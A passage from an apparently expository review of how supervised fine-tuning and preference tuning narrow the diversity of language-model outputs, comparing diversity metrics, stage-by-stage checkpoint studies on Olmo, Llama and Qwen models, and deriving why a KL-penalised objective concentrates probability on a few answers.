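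where the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. As Schaeffer and colleagues showed, answers on one topic score as fairly similar even when their ideas differ, so the figure needs a baseline.

An embedding may also miss the difference that matters for a task. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether common measures could distinguish different approaches to a mathematics problem. Neither n-gram measures nor embedding distance did so reliably once the differences went beyond coarse surface features. Three other embedding models, including two made for computer code, gave the same result.

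Average distance also becomes less sensitive to added groups as their number grows. If a large sample divides evenly into m completely different groups, the average distance is 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on simulated data and Wikipedia texts. They separately varied the number of groups, how evenly the texts were divided among them, and how far apart the groups were. Several alternatives beat average distance, the most widely used measure, on all three.

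The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed from the way ecologists count species, is easier to interpret. It gives the effective number of different answers in a sample. The calculation starts with a table K of the similarity between every pair of answers, with 1 for identical and 0 for completely different. Dividing the table by the number of answers n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

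Vendi = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ )

Suppose the first two of four answers are identical, and the last two are identical to each other but completely different from the first two. The rows of the table are then (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Dividing the table by 4 gives eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, so the score is 2. Four identical answers would score 1, and four completely different ones would score 4.

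Two samples can still have the same score even though they lack variety for different reasons. If three of the four answers are identical and the fourth is completely different, the eigenvalues are ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.75. Two identical pairs with a similarity of 0.5 between them produce the same eigenvalues and the same score. The first sample mostly repeats one answer, while the second is split evenly between two related answers.

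The Vendi score also depends on how similarity is calculated. Karouzos and colleagues compute both the Vendi score and average distance from the same embeddings, and warn that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that three embedding-based measures, including the Vendi score, ranked its experimental conditions in nearly the same order, but a lexical measure did not necessarily match that order.

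Contradiction scores use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average over both orders. The score is 1 minus the average over all pairs. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, a score of 1 means they are logically unrelated, and a higher score means contradictions outweigh implications.

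These classifiers learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by their position in each answer, while Kirk and colleagues sample them. Either method can pair unrelated sentences. A high score is also ambiguous. When answers on contested topics contradicted one another, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model had expressed several viewpoints or been incoherent.

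### Matching a target and comparing stories

Measuring the match with a target requires a known distribution. For shares pᵢ in the model's answers and qᵢ in the target, the total variation distance that Jang and colleagues used is

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance ignores how far apart two answers are. On a five-point survey scale, moving an answer from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts the same as moving it to "strongly disagree". The measure also requires a list of possible answers, so it suits surveys but not short stories. Chance also raises the distance, especially when there are many options. In 200 draws, a fair generator of numbers from 1 to 100 would have an expected distance of about 0.27 from an even spread, compared with about 0.03 for a fair coin.

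D K and Hatzel compare stories by asking which of two texts is closer to a third, which lets a judge consider plot as well as wording. When the third text was a human story and the other two came from different models, the two human judges agreed in only 73% of cases, well below their overall rate. The embedding-based method matched the human judges no better than chance on these comparisons, though there were only 11 of them.

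The results also depend on which other writers are in the pool. The self-similarity rate for human writers differed greatly between the pool with leading models and the pool with small Olmo models, and it was 21.6% alongside mid-sized open models. The human stories were the same each time, so the rate can't serve as an absolute score for human variety.

### A case where the measures disagree

Karouzos and colleagues applied four measures to stories from versions of Olmo 3. The table shows results for the base model, the Think version (which reasons before it answers), and the Instruct version (which answers directly).

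| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Semantic diversity (embedding distance) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of answers out of 16 (Vendi) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Contradiction score (NLI) | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

EAD for the stories more than tripled after tuning, but embedding distance fell by more than 60%, and the contradiction score hardly changed for Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models express much the same content in more varied words.

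This is plausible, but repetition may also help explain the base model's low lexical score. Text that gets stuck in a loop, as GPT-2's sometimes did, adds to the total number of n-grams without adding new ones. Some of the rise in EAD could therefore come from less repetition within each story rather than more variety between stories. The pattern also doesn't hold for one set of news summaries, where Think scored lower than the base model on both measures, with EAD falling from 0.67 to 0.59 and embedding distance from 0.45 to 0.09.

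*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* reports the opposite pattern, in which preference tuning reduced variety in words and sentence structure but preserved variety in meaning. It counted differences in meaning only among outputs that met a quality threshold, so a tuned model could score higher on variety by producing more usable answers. The two results can both be true because they measure different things.

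Lexical and semantic measures, even when they agree, do not show which features of a story have become uniform. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work and instead examines themes, emotions and style. A 2026 workshop paper, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, examines a story's emotional arc (how its mood rises and falls) and its type of opening. Both became less varied even after training designed to preserve diversity. Developers of such training methods usually judge them by lexical and embedding scores, which could improve without any change in these patterns. For example, two stories with different characters and settings can be far apart as embeddings and still begin the same way and move from grief to hope. The paper tentatively suggests that training amplifies preferences implicit in the reward.

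### What can distort a comparison

Length is the most common problem, because tuned models tend to write longer answers and most measures of variety change with length. Embedding models compress a long answer into a list of numbers of fixed length, often by averaging, which can blur details. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity when they tested models that follow general instructions, and suspected that their measures did not work well on such long outputs.

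Karouzos and colleagues found no consistent relationship between answer length and diversity. For example, answers to one set of mathematics problems averaged 137 words and had a semantic diversity of 0.13, while answers to a set of misleading questions averaged 142 words and had a semantic diversity of 0.26. These figures are averages over 13 models, so they only show differences between tasks. Length could still have an effect when a base model and its tuned version answer the same prompt.

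Incoherent text can also score as varied. If a base model's outputs go off topic in 16 different ways, their embeddings will be widely scattered. D K and Hatzel left the Olmo base model out of their study because its stories were incoherent and broke the word limit. This kept incoherent text out of the results, but it also means the study can't show how much variety the first stage of tuning removed. Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting a measure of quality alongside the Vendi score, and some researchers count only correct answers.

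Wrong answers have a similar effect. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think model from reasoning before it answered grade-school mathematics problems, its contradiction score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 while its accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. Semantic diversity stayed at 0.05. The researchers attribute the rise to more varied wrong answers.

The number of samples limits what any of these measures can detect. An answer with a probability of 2% has a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 16 draws and a 98% chance in 200. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of samples, so a score of 3 from 16 answers isn't comparable to a score of 3 from 200. Yang and colleagues warn that simple estimates of entropy from sampled tokens are too low when there are few samples, because they miss rare tokens.

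Studies also differ in their sampling settings. Kirk and colleagues used T = 1, while Karouzos and colleagues used T = 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model. The recommended settings for the base model were T = 1 and a top-p of 0.7. Switching the base model from these to the settings Karouzos and colleagues used lowered semantic diversity by 11%, EAD by 18% and the contradiction score by 3%, far less than the differences in semantic diversity between base and tuned models. The lower temperature reduces variety while the higher top-p restores some of it, so the test does not isolate the effect of temperature. It also does not show how the base model would score at T = 1 with no tokens removed.

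Chat software wraps each request in a template of role labels and special markers, which base models usually don't use. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these templates reduce the variety of answers, even at high temperatures. If researchers give the template only to the tuned model, some of the difference they measure may come from the template.

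## Comparisons of models before and after each training stage

Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after every stage of training. Researchers can give the same prompts to the base, SFT and preference-tuned models and see which stages make the outputs less varied. Early comparisons drew attention to preference tuning, but later ones, which included the base model, found that SFT often reduces variety at least as much.

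### Early comparisons

Kirk and colleagues trained their own summarising models from LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta. They used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. After RLHF, variety dropped a lot among summaries of the same post and a little across posts, but the drop did not appear in the contradiction scores. Five sizes of OPT, an older model family, showed similar trends.

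They also tried using the reward model without reinforcement learning, in a method called best-of-16, where the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were about as varied in words and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain why the RLHF model wrote similar text about different posts, and the reinforcement learning itself probably contributed. But picking one of 16 samples is fairly mild selection, and stronger selection might have narrowed the text too.

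When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty coefficient β, quality fell as expected, but the outputs for each prompt also became less varied. This was surprising because a larger penalty keeps the tuned model closer to the more varied SFT model. Kirk and colleagues did not explain the drop in variety.

Their diversity comparison shows that RLHF removed variety that SFT had left in place, but it had no base model, so it can't show how much SFT had already removed. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured the variety of next-token predictions separately from the variety of finished answers at each step of a controlled pipeline. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, which supports gwern's point that token entropy and the variety of whole texts don't always change together.

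*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three of the tuned versions came from successive stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, and the fourth was Meta's own assistant. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, every version favoured 7, but the base models did so only slightly. By the chi-squared statistic, the tuned models were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base models. The SFT model was the closest to even of the tuned versions.

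West and Potts also asked the models for lists of ten numbers. The tuned models' lists covered the range more evenly than their single answers did, but the lists avoided repetition. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers should contain about three repeats. Three was the most common number of repeats in the base models' lists, while zero was the most common for every tuned model.

The models then played two games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. The opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. A perfectly random player would break even in rock paper scissors and escape six times out of seven in hide and seek, which had seven hiding places. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

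| Version | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu after final reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

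SFT did more damage than DPO in hide and seek, where the 8B model lost 52 points from SFT and 32 from DPO. In rock paper scissors, DPO did at least twice as much damage as SFT at both model sizes. Both results come from the same checkpoints, and the games are rather similar, so a ranking of the stages from a single task is weak evidence of how they rank on others.

West and Potts finished with a small poetry contest judged by people. The base models wrote the most original poems in every case, while tuning seemed to make the poems more pleasant but less original.

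### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of training stages so far. They took 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model, and drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Three checkpoints belong to the Think line, three to the Instruct line and six to RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

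| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Instruct row, the SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. After SFT on the Instruct data, the loss was only 38%. Across tasks, this second round of SFT restored a median of 40% of the diversity that SFT on the Think data had removed.

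The two datasets differ in several ways. The Think examples are worked reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct dataset's roughly 2.2 million examples come from a wider range of sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models. They also leave out the reasoning and teach the model to call software functions. Karouzos and colleagues think the number of sources matters most, and advise developers who want variety not to rely on one or two teachers. That is plausible, but the other differences could also have contributed, as could retraining a model that had already collapsed.

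Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested the effect of the number of sources more directly. They fine-tuned models on machine-written text and found that text from more varied sources could reduce the narrowing of the output distribution. They did not follow the models through preference tuning, so their result supports the explanation only for the SFT stage.

DPO seems to reduce diversity far more in the Instruct line than in the Think line, but the Instruct model also had more diversity left to lose. It had 62% of the base model's diversity before DPO and 39% after, a relative loss of 37%. SFT had already reduced its diversity by almost the same proportion, 38%. The Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity before DPO and lost about a tenth of that. The two lines were also trained on somewhat different preference pairs, although Karouzos and colleagues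 believe the state of the model before DPO mattered more.

Both lines end up with about a third of the original diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but not the level it falls to. Two lines are weak evidence for a common final level, especially since one starts from a checkpoint of the other.

The loss of diversity also varies widely between tasks. Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which uses questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Reinforcement learning causes little or no loss on average, but in the Instruct line it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school mathematics problems, the largest loss at any single stage apart from SFT. A reward for correct answers does not encourage the model to keep several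 routes to the same answer.

RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive given how little its training improved the model. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems, compared with 93% for Think. On stories, it kept almost all of the base model's variety, but an automatic judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. None of its rewards concerned stories, so the training apparently didn't change how the model wrote them. Diversity also varied with the kind of reward. Versions trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and versions trained on code kept 88%.

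### Suppressing the reasoning text

The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This could itself make the answers less varied, because a model that works through a problem in a standard way may tend to reach the same answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues placed an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply from all three Think checkpoints, so that the model had to answer straight away. Their main measurements covered only the final answers, because they had removed the reasoning text before calculating diversity.

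Semantic diversity stayed about the same at every stage and in every category of task, but accuracy fell by 32% on one set of programming problems and on geometry. In the test, diversity rose most on stories, where embedding distance increased by 0.046. That recovered only about a seventh of the 0.34 lost between the base model and Think on that task.

The Think checkpoints had not learned to work with an empty reasoning section, so they may have behaved oddly when given one. Still, the result makes it unlikely that reasoning text is the main cause of the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the cause is in the trained weights. Switching a reasoning model to direct replies therefore probably won't make its answers more varied.

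### The branching factor at each stage

Yang and colleagues found a less uniform difference when they measured the branching factor. Over a whole answer, base models had a branching factor two to five times that of tuned models. The gap can be wider at the start, where tuning lowered the branching factor from 12 to 1.2 in one case. Tuning also affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

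To measure the effect of each stage separately, Yang and colleagues used a story-writing task and the published checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT. Yang and colleagues suggest that scale and the training recipe both matter, but comparing two models isn't enough to tell which caused the reversal.

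In a third set of checkpoints, from an open RLHF project, the branching factor fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after SFT. Starting from the SFT model, DPO and PPO (the reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF) each lowered it to about 2.17.

Another variant, iterative DPO, kept more of the variety. It repeatedly collects new judgements on the model's latest answers instead of using one fixed set of pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that this covers possible answers that a fixed set would miss. They present the whole comparison as a case study, since other developers use different data and settings.

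### Steering a base model with a few words

The large gap at the start of answers led Yang and colleagues to hypothesize that a base model may already contain narrow, predictable ways of continuing a text, which it follows once the text sounds like an assistant's reply. Tuning would then only have to make the typical opening words more likely.

In one test, the untuned Llama 3 70B wrote answers with occasional help from a much smaller tuned model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Whenever the large model's most likely next token had a low probability, the small model supplied a single word before the large model continued. Most of these interventions came early in the answer. After them, the large model's branching factor dropped quickly, although its weights had not changed.

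The design favours the hypothesis to some extent. The small model supplied words exactly where the large model's predictions were uncertain, which removed some of the uncertain choices by construction. Those words may have carried information about the answer's content as well as its style.

Inserted text does not always lower the branching factor. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, and the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. This happened in both base and tuned models, so some narrowing over the course of an answer is not caused by tuning.

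Their hypothesis is compatible with the finding that suppressing reasoning text doesn't restore variety. Tuning could change the weights so that the model reliably produces certain openings, while the rest of the answer follows patterns the base model already had. If so, the alternatives would still exist in the tuned model, but ordinary sampling would rarely reach them.

### Errors in sampling from a stated distribution

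Jang and colleagues ran their sampling tasks on OLMo 2 at each training stage and found that its samples matched the requested distributions less closely after each one. The mean total variation distance from those distributions rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO contributed about equally, adding 0.085 and 0.090. The increase of 0.031 after RLVR is less certain, because in their comparison of other model families a repeat run changed some averages by as much as 0.04.

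The decline in a model's ability to sample seems to come from the kind of training rather than the amount. Jang and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. A version trained on trillions of additional tokens, largely code, but not taught to follow instructions scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 (lower is better). The version tuned to follow instructions scored 0.540.

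They also varied the strength of the tuning. Subtracting the base model's weights θ_base from the tuned model's weights θ_tuned gives the total change that tuning made. They then added a fraction α of that change back to the base model:

θ(α) = θ_base + α · (θ_tuned − θ_base)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 makes the change from base to tuned a quarter larger than the developers made it. The prompt stayed the same throughout. The table shows the mean distance from the requested distribution.

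| Change in weights | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to tuned | 0.198 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

As α increased, the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo 2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5. The models' answers became more concentrated rather than erratic, which is evidence against the possibility that the error increased simply because exaggerating the weights broke the models. The OLMo 2 result is especially useful for locating the cause because the change in weights came from SFT alone.

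### SFT without preference tuning

The 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant offers a simpler test because it had no preference tuning; its developers describe it as a product of SFT without RLHF. Jang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.45 for it, against 0.20 for its base model. The gap is smaller for Llama 3.1, which did go through RLHF and went from 0.19 to 0.34.

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) applied SFT to three models that had only been trained to predict text. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores, from 0 to 100, the overlap in words and phrases between answers to the same prompt. On short instructions, the overlap rose from 13.9 to 45.0 in OLMo 2 13B, from 12.7 to 44.5 in a Mistral model and from 8.4 to 35.9 in Pythia. On stories, it roughly doubled in the OLMo and Mistral models and rose even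 more in Pythia. An automatic judge rated the answers higher after SFT in every case.

Among the six models, only Qwen3 8B wrote slightly more varied stories after the researchers' SFT than before. Its developers had already tuned it, and it still attempted step-by-step reasoning even when not prompted to. SFT can therefore increase variety in a model that has already been tuned, as it did in the Instruct line of Olmo 3. A study that starts from such a model may miss the loss of variety that SFT causes in a base model.

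The Self-BLEU results can be consistent with the rise in lexical diversity (EAD) in Olmo 3, because Self-BLEU compares each answer with the others, whereas EAD also falls when a single answer repeats itself.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) also found that most of the loss of variety occurs during SFT. It compares the answers of 105 models to 96 prompts, along with those of models from the separate stages of three open training pipelines, two from the Olmo 3 family and one from Tülu 3. After SFT, the models' answers were much more similar to those of other models and had lower entropy. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little, and in Tülu they slightly reversed the effect.

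Asked to "Pick a word", the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After SFT, "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, so the model can't have picked up this habit just by copying a frequent answer. SFT may instead have taught it a general style of answering that the word fits. Two smaller pipelines never produced the word at any stage.

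*The One-Word Census* cautions that a base model treats a prompt as text to continue and may not answer it. During SFT the model learns to answer, so a drop in variety at that stage is partly a drop in irrelevant text. This caution applies to nearly all of these comparisons.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) controls for answer length, another common problem. It uses a language model to measure how surprising each new answer is, given the earlier ones. If the answers are all alike, the later ones are less surprising. Across the stages of OLMo 2 7B, variety fell at SFT, again at DPO and again at RLVR. The researchers had registered these three predictions in advance, and all three held on two sets of prompts.

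On reasoning tasks, the loss of diversity during SFT makes repeated attempts less useful. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* tracks, over the course of training, pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. During SFT, pass@1 improved while pass@k quickly got worse, because the model converged on one line of reasoning and one final answer per question. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not restore pass@k.

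The length of SFT also affects how much diversity a model loses. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), longer SFT narrowed the output distribution of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model before reinforcement learning began. The checkpoints with the best single answers were the worst starting points for reinforcement learning, though a larger DeepSeek model did not show this reversal. Two developers who both report an "SFT stage" may have trained for very different lengths of time, and so may have lost different amounts of diversity at that stage.

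### Fine-tuned models that vary too much

It would be wrong to conclude that SFT always narrows a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with the specific population whose answers they were supposed to imitate. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same:

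C(p) = Σₐ p(a)²

The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability, the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, divided by the population's. If people split evenly between two options, two random people's answers match half the time. If a model's answers split 90 to 10, two of them match 82% of the time, so R is 1.64. The model varies too little when R is above 1 and too much when R is below 1.

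Skobelev and colleagues split the expected error into three parts. Writing q for the model's distribution after one training run, p for the target and b for the average error over many runs, they obtain

E[R] = 1 + (variance of q + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

The variance term reflects chance differences between training samples. Suppose the true split is 50 to 50, and two training runs on small samples learn 70 to 30 and 30 to 70. Their average is correct, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50, so each model's answers vary too little. The squared error ‖b‖² also raises R, while the last term can raise or lower it. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the population's common answers, as a model with a very flat starting distribution does. If it then outweighs the other two terms, the model's answers vary too much.

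On programming problems, two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than the people whose solutions served as the target, while two of Google's Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The median ratios of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models' ratios towards 1.

The same four models also answered questions from three large opinion surveys, each time as a member of a described demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of them had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on smaller datasets could move a model further from the human level. The one model that had started near that level first rose to 2.22 on one survey and later recovered.

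Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on the error:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The divergence on the right is essentially the SFT objective, so a model that matches its target closely enough must have about the same variety as the target. This guarantee is useful for survey answers, which are a single token, but much weaker for long texts, where the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token answer reaches 2 nats, and the bound then exceeds 1, the largest difference possible.

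A model can also have the correct collision ratio while favouring the wrong answers, since reversing a 70/30 split leaves the collision probability unchanged. The four models were already tuned assistants when the experiment began, so the experiment does not measure what SFT does to a base model.

The experiment shows that SFT pulls a model towards the variety of its training examples. A model trained on the answers of thousands of survey respondents who disagree with one another comes to vary about as much as they do, while a model that faithfully imitates two teacher models becomes narrow because the teachers give mostly similar answers.

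### When training favours only one side

By contrast, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, made the training signal as one-sided as possible. They used questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each end. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

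All three methods produced "default collapse", in which the models increasingly answered neutral questions with the answer that training had favoured, even on topics absent from the training data. With SFT, this happened on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The preference also appeared when the models replied in their own words, although they had been trained only on multiple-choice questions.

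The models also became harder to steer. At first they took either side when told to, but with further training they chose the favoured answer whichever side the prompt asked for. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this worse. Ordinary mode collapse can be less severe. GPT-4o could not produce a 70/30 mixture of two answers, but it did switch from one answer to the other when the percentages in the prompt changed.

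A model that fails to follow such an instruction may still recognize which answer fits the requested view, or it may have lost that ability. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking models which of the two answers expressed a given view. The models usually failed this test on the same questions where steering failed. The team then briefly trained the final Llama checkpoints on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. Some of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts.

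No developer would train a general assistant on a single value like this, so the experiment can't show how much steerability released models have lost. But SFT, DPO and RLHF did the same kind of damage when the signal was equally one-sided, which makes it harder to treat mode collapse as peculiar to preference tuning.

### How much each stage accounts for

The studies use different units, but we can roughly calculate from each how the loss divides between SFT and preference tuning. The table gives SFT's share of the loss up to the end of preference tuning, before any later reinforcement learning. The entries for Yang and colleagues are ranges because their DPO figure could be a percentage of either the base model's branching factor or the SFT model's.

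| Model | What was measured | Source | Share due to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Semantic diversity | Karouzos and colleagues | 94% |
| Open RLHF project | Branching factor | Yang and colleagues | 90% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Branching factor | Yang and colleagues | 67–78% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | Semantic diversity | Karouzos and colleagues | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 with Tülu, 8B and 70B | Hide and seek score | West and Potts | 62% and 55% |
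| OLMo 2 | Distance from requested distribution | Jang and colleagues | 49% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | Branching factor | Yang and colleagues | 37–41% |
| Llama 3.1 with Tülu, 8B and 70B | Rock paper scissors score | West and Potts | 29% and 33% |

SFT accounts for roughly half the loss of variety or more in most rows, and for about a third in the others. Preference tuning nearly always reduces variety further. Its effect ranges from slight, as in the open RLHF project, to at least twice that of SFT, as in rock paper scissors. The evidence suggests that both stages contribute to the loss, rather than RLHF alone.

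These shares probably overstate how much SFT narrows a model's output. SFT comes first, when there is most variety to lose, and its share includes the removal of the base model's irrelevant text. Preference tuning can only reduce the variety that is left. None of these studies applied preference tuning directly to a base model, which would show how much variety it removes when it comes first. RL-Zero comes closest, but its rewards came mostly from checkable tasks rather than human preferences.

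Studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Kirk and colleagues started from an SFT model, so any loss they found had to come from RLHF. Others included the base model but used different tasks, and the two games show that the task alone can change which stage looks worse. The studies also used different measures. The branching factor counts every choice of wording, embedding distance mostly ignores wording, and the sampling tasks test an ability that a model could lose while still writing varied stories.

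The remaining differences probably depend largely on how many sources the SFT examples come from, how much those sources disagree, and how long the model trains on them. The loss function also matters, because Klypa and Cherednichenko got more varied answers from the same examples by changing it. A cleaner test would use one base model, vary only the number of teachers behind its SFT examples, and keep every later stage the same. Karouzos and colleagues list direct tests of the data as future work.

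## Theory: why the training objective favours a few answers

SFT narrows the range of a model's answers, and preference tuning usually narrows it further, partly because of the training objective. For RLHF with a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the distribution over answers that maximises this objective. When the penalty's weight, β, is small, that distribution can put nearly all its probability on one answer, even if the raters disagreed about which answer was better.

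### The distribution that scores best

With the KL divergence written out, the objective for a single prompt is

J(π) = E[ r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) ]

Now multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective makes the reference terms cancel and leaves

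J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only distribution that maximises the objective. DPO has the same optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

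In a comparison of two answers, Z cancels:

log[ π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ] = log[ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β

Tuning therefore adds the reward gap between two answers, divided by β, to their log-odds under the reference model. At β = 0.1, a one-point gap adds 10 nats, which multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000.

The same formula applies to groups of answers, and the optimum loses variety only in features that affect the reward. Suppose a reward depends only on how a story ends. The probability of every story with the best ending is multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between these stories stay as they were in the reference model. The optimum could then have a single ending and many ways of wording it, much like the wedding parties in OpenAI's positive-sentiment experiment.

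### From an 80/20 preference to a million to one

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this means when raters disagree. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that best fits these judgements is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives 13.9 nats. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the tuned model's odds are

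(0.8 / 0.2)^(1/β) = 4¹⁰ ≈ 1,050,000 to 1

The minority answer, which one rater in five preferred, would appear about once in a million samples. Even if the reference model had favoured the minority answer by 100 to 1, the optimum would still favour the majority answer by about 10,000 to 1.

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table gives the optimal probability of the more popular of two answers, again assuming that the reference model gives both equal probability.

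| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. At β = 0.01, even a 51 to 49 preference makes one answer dominant.

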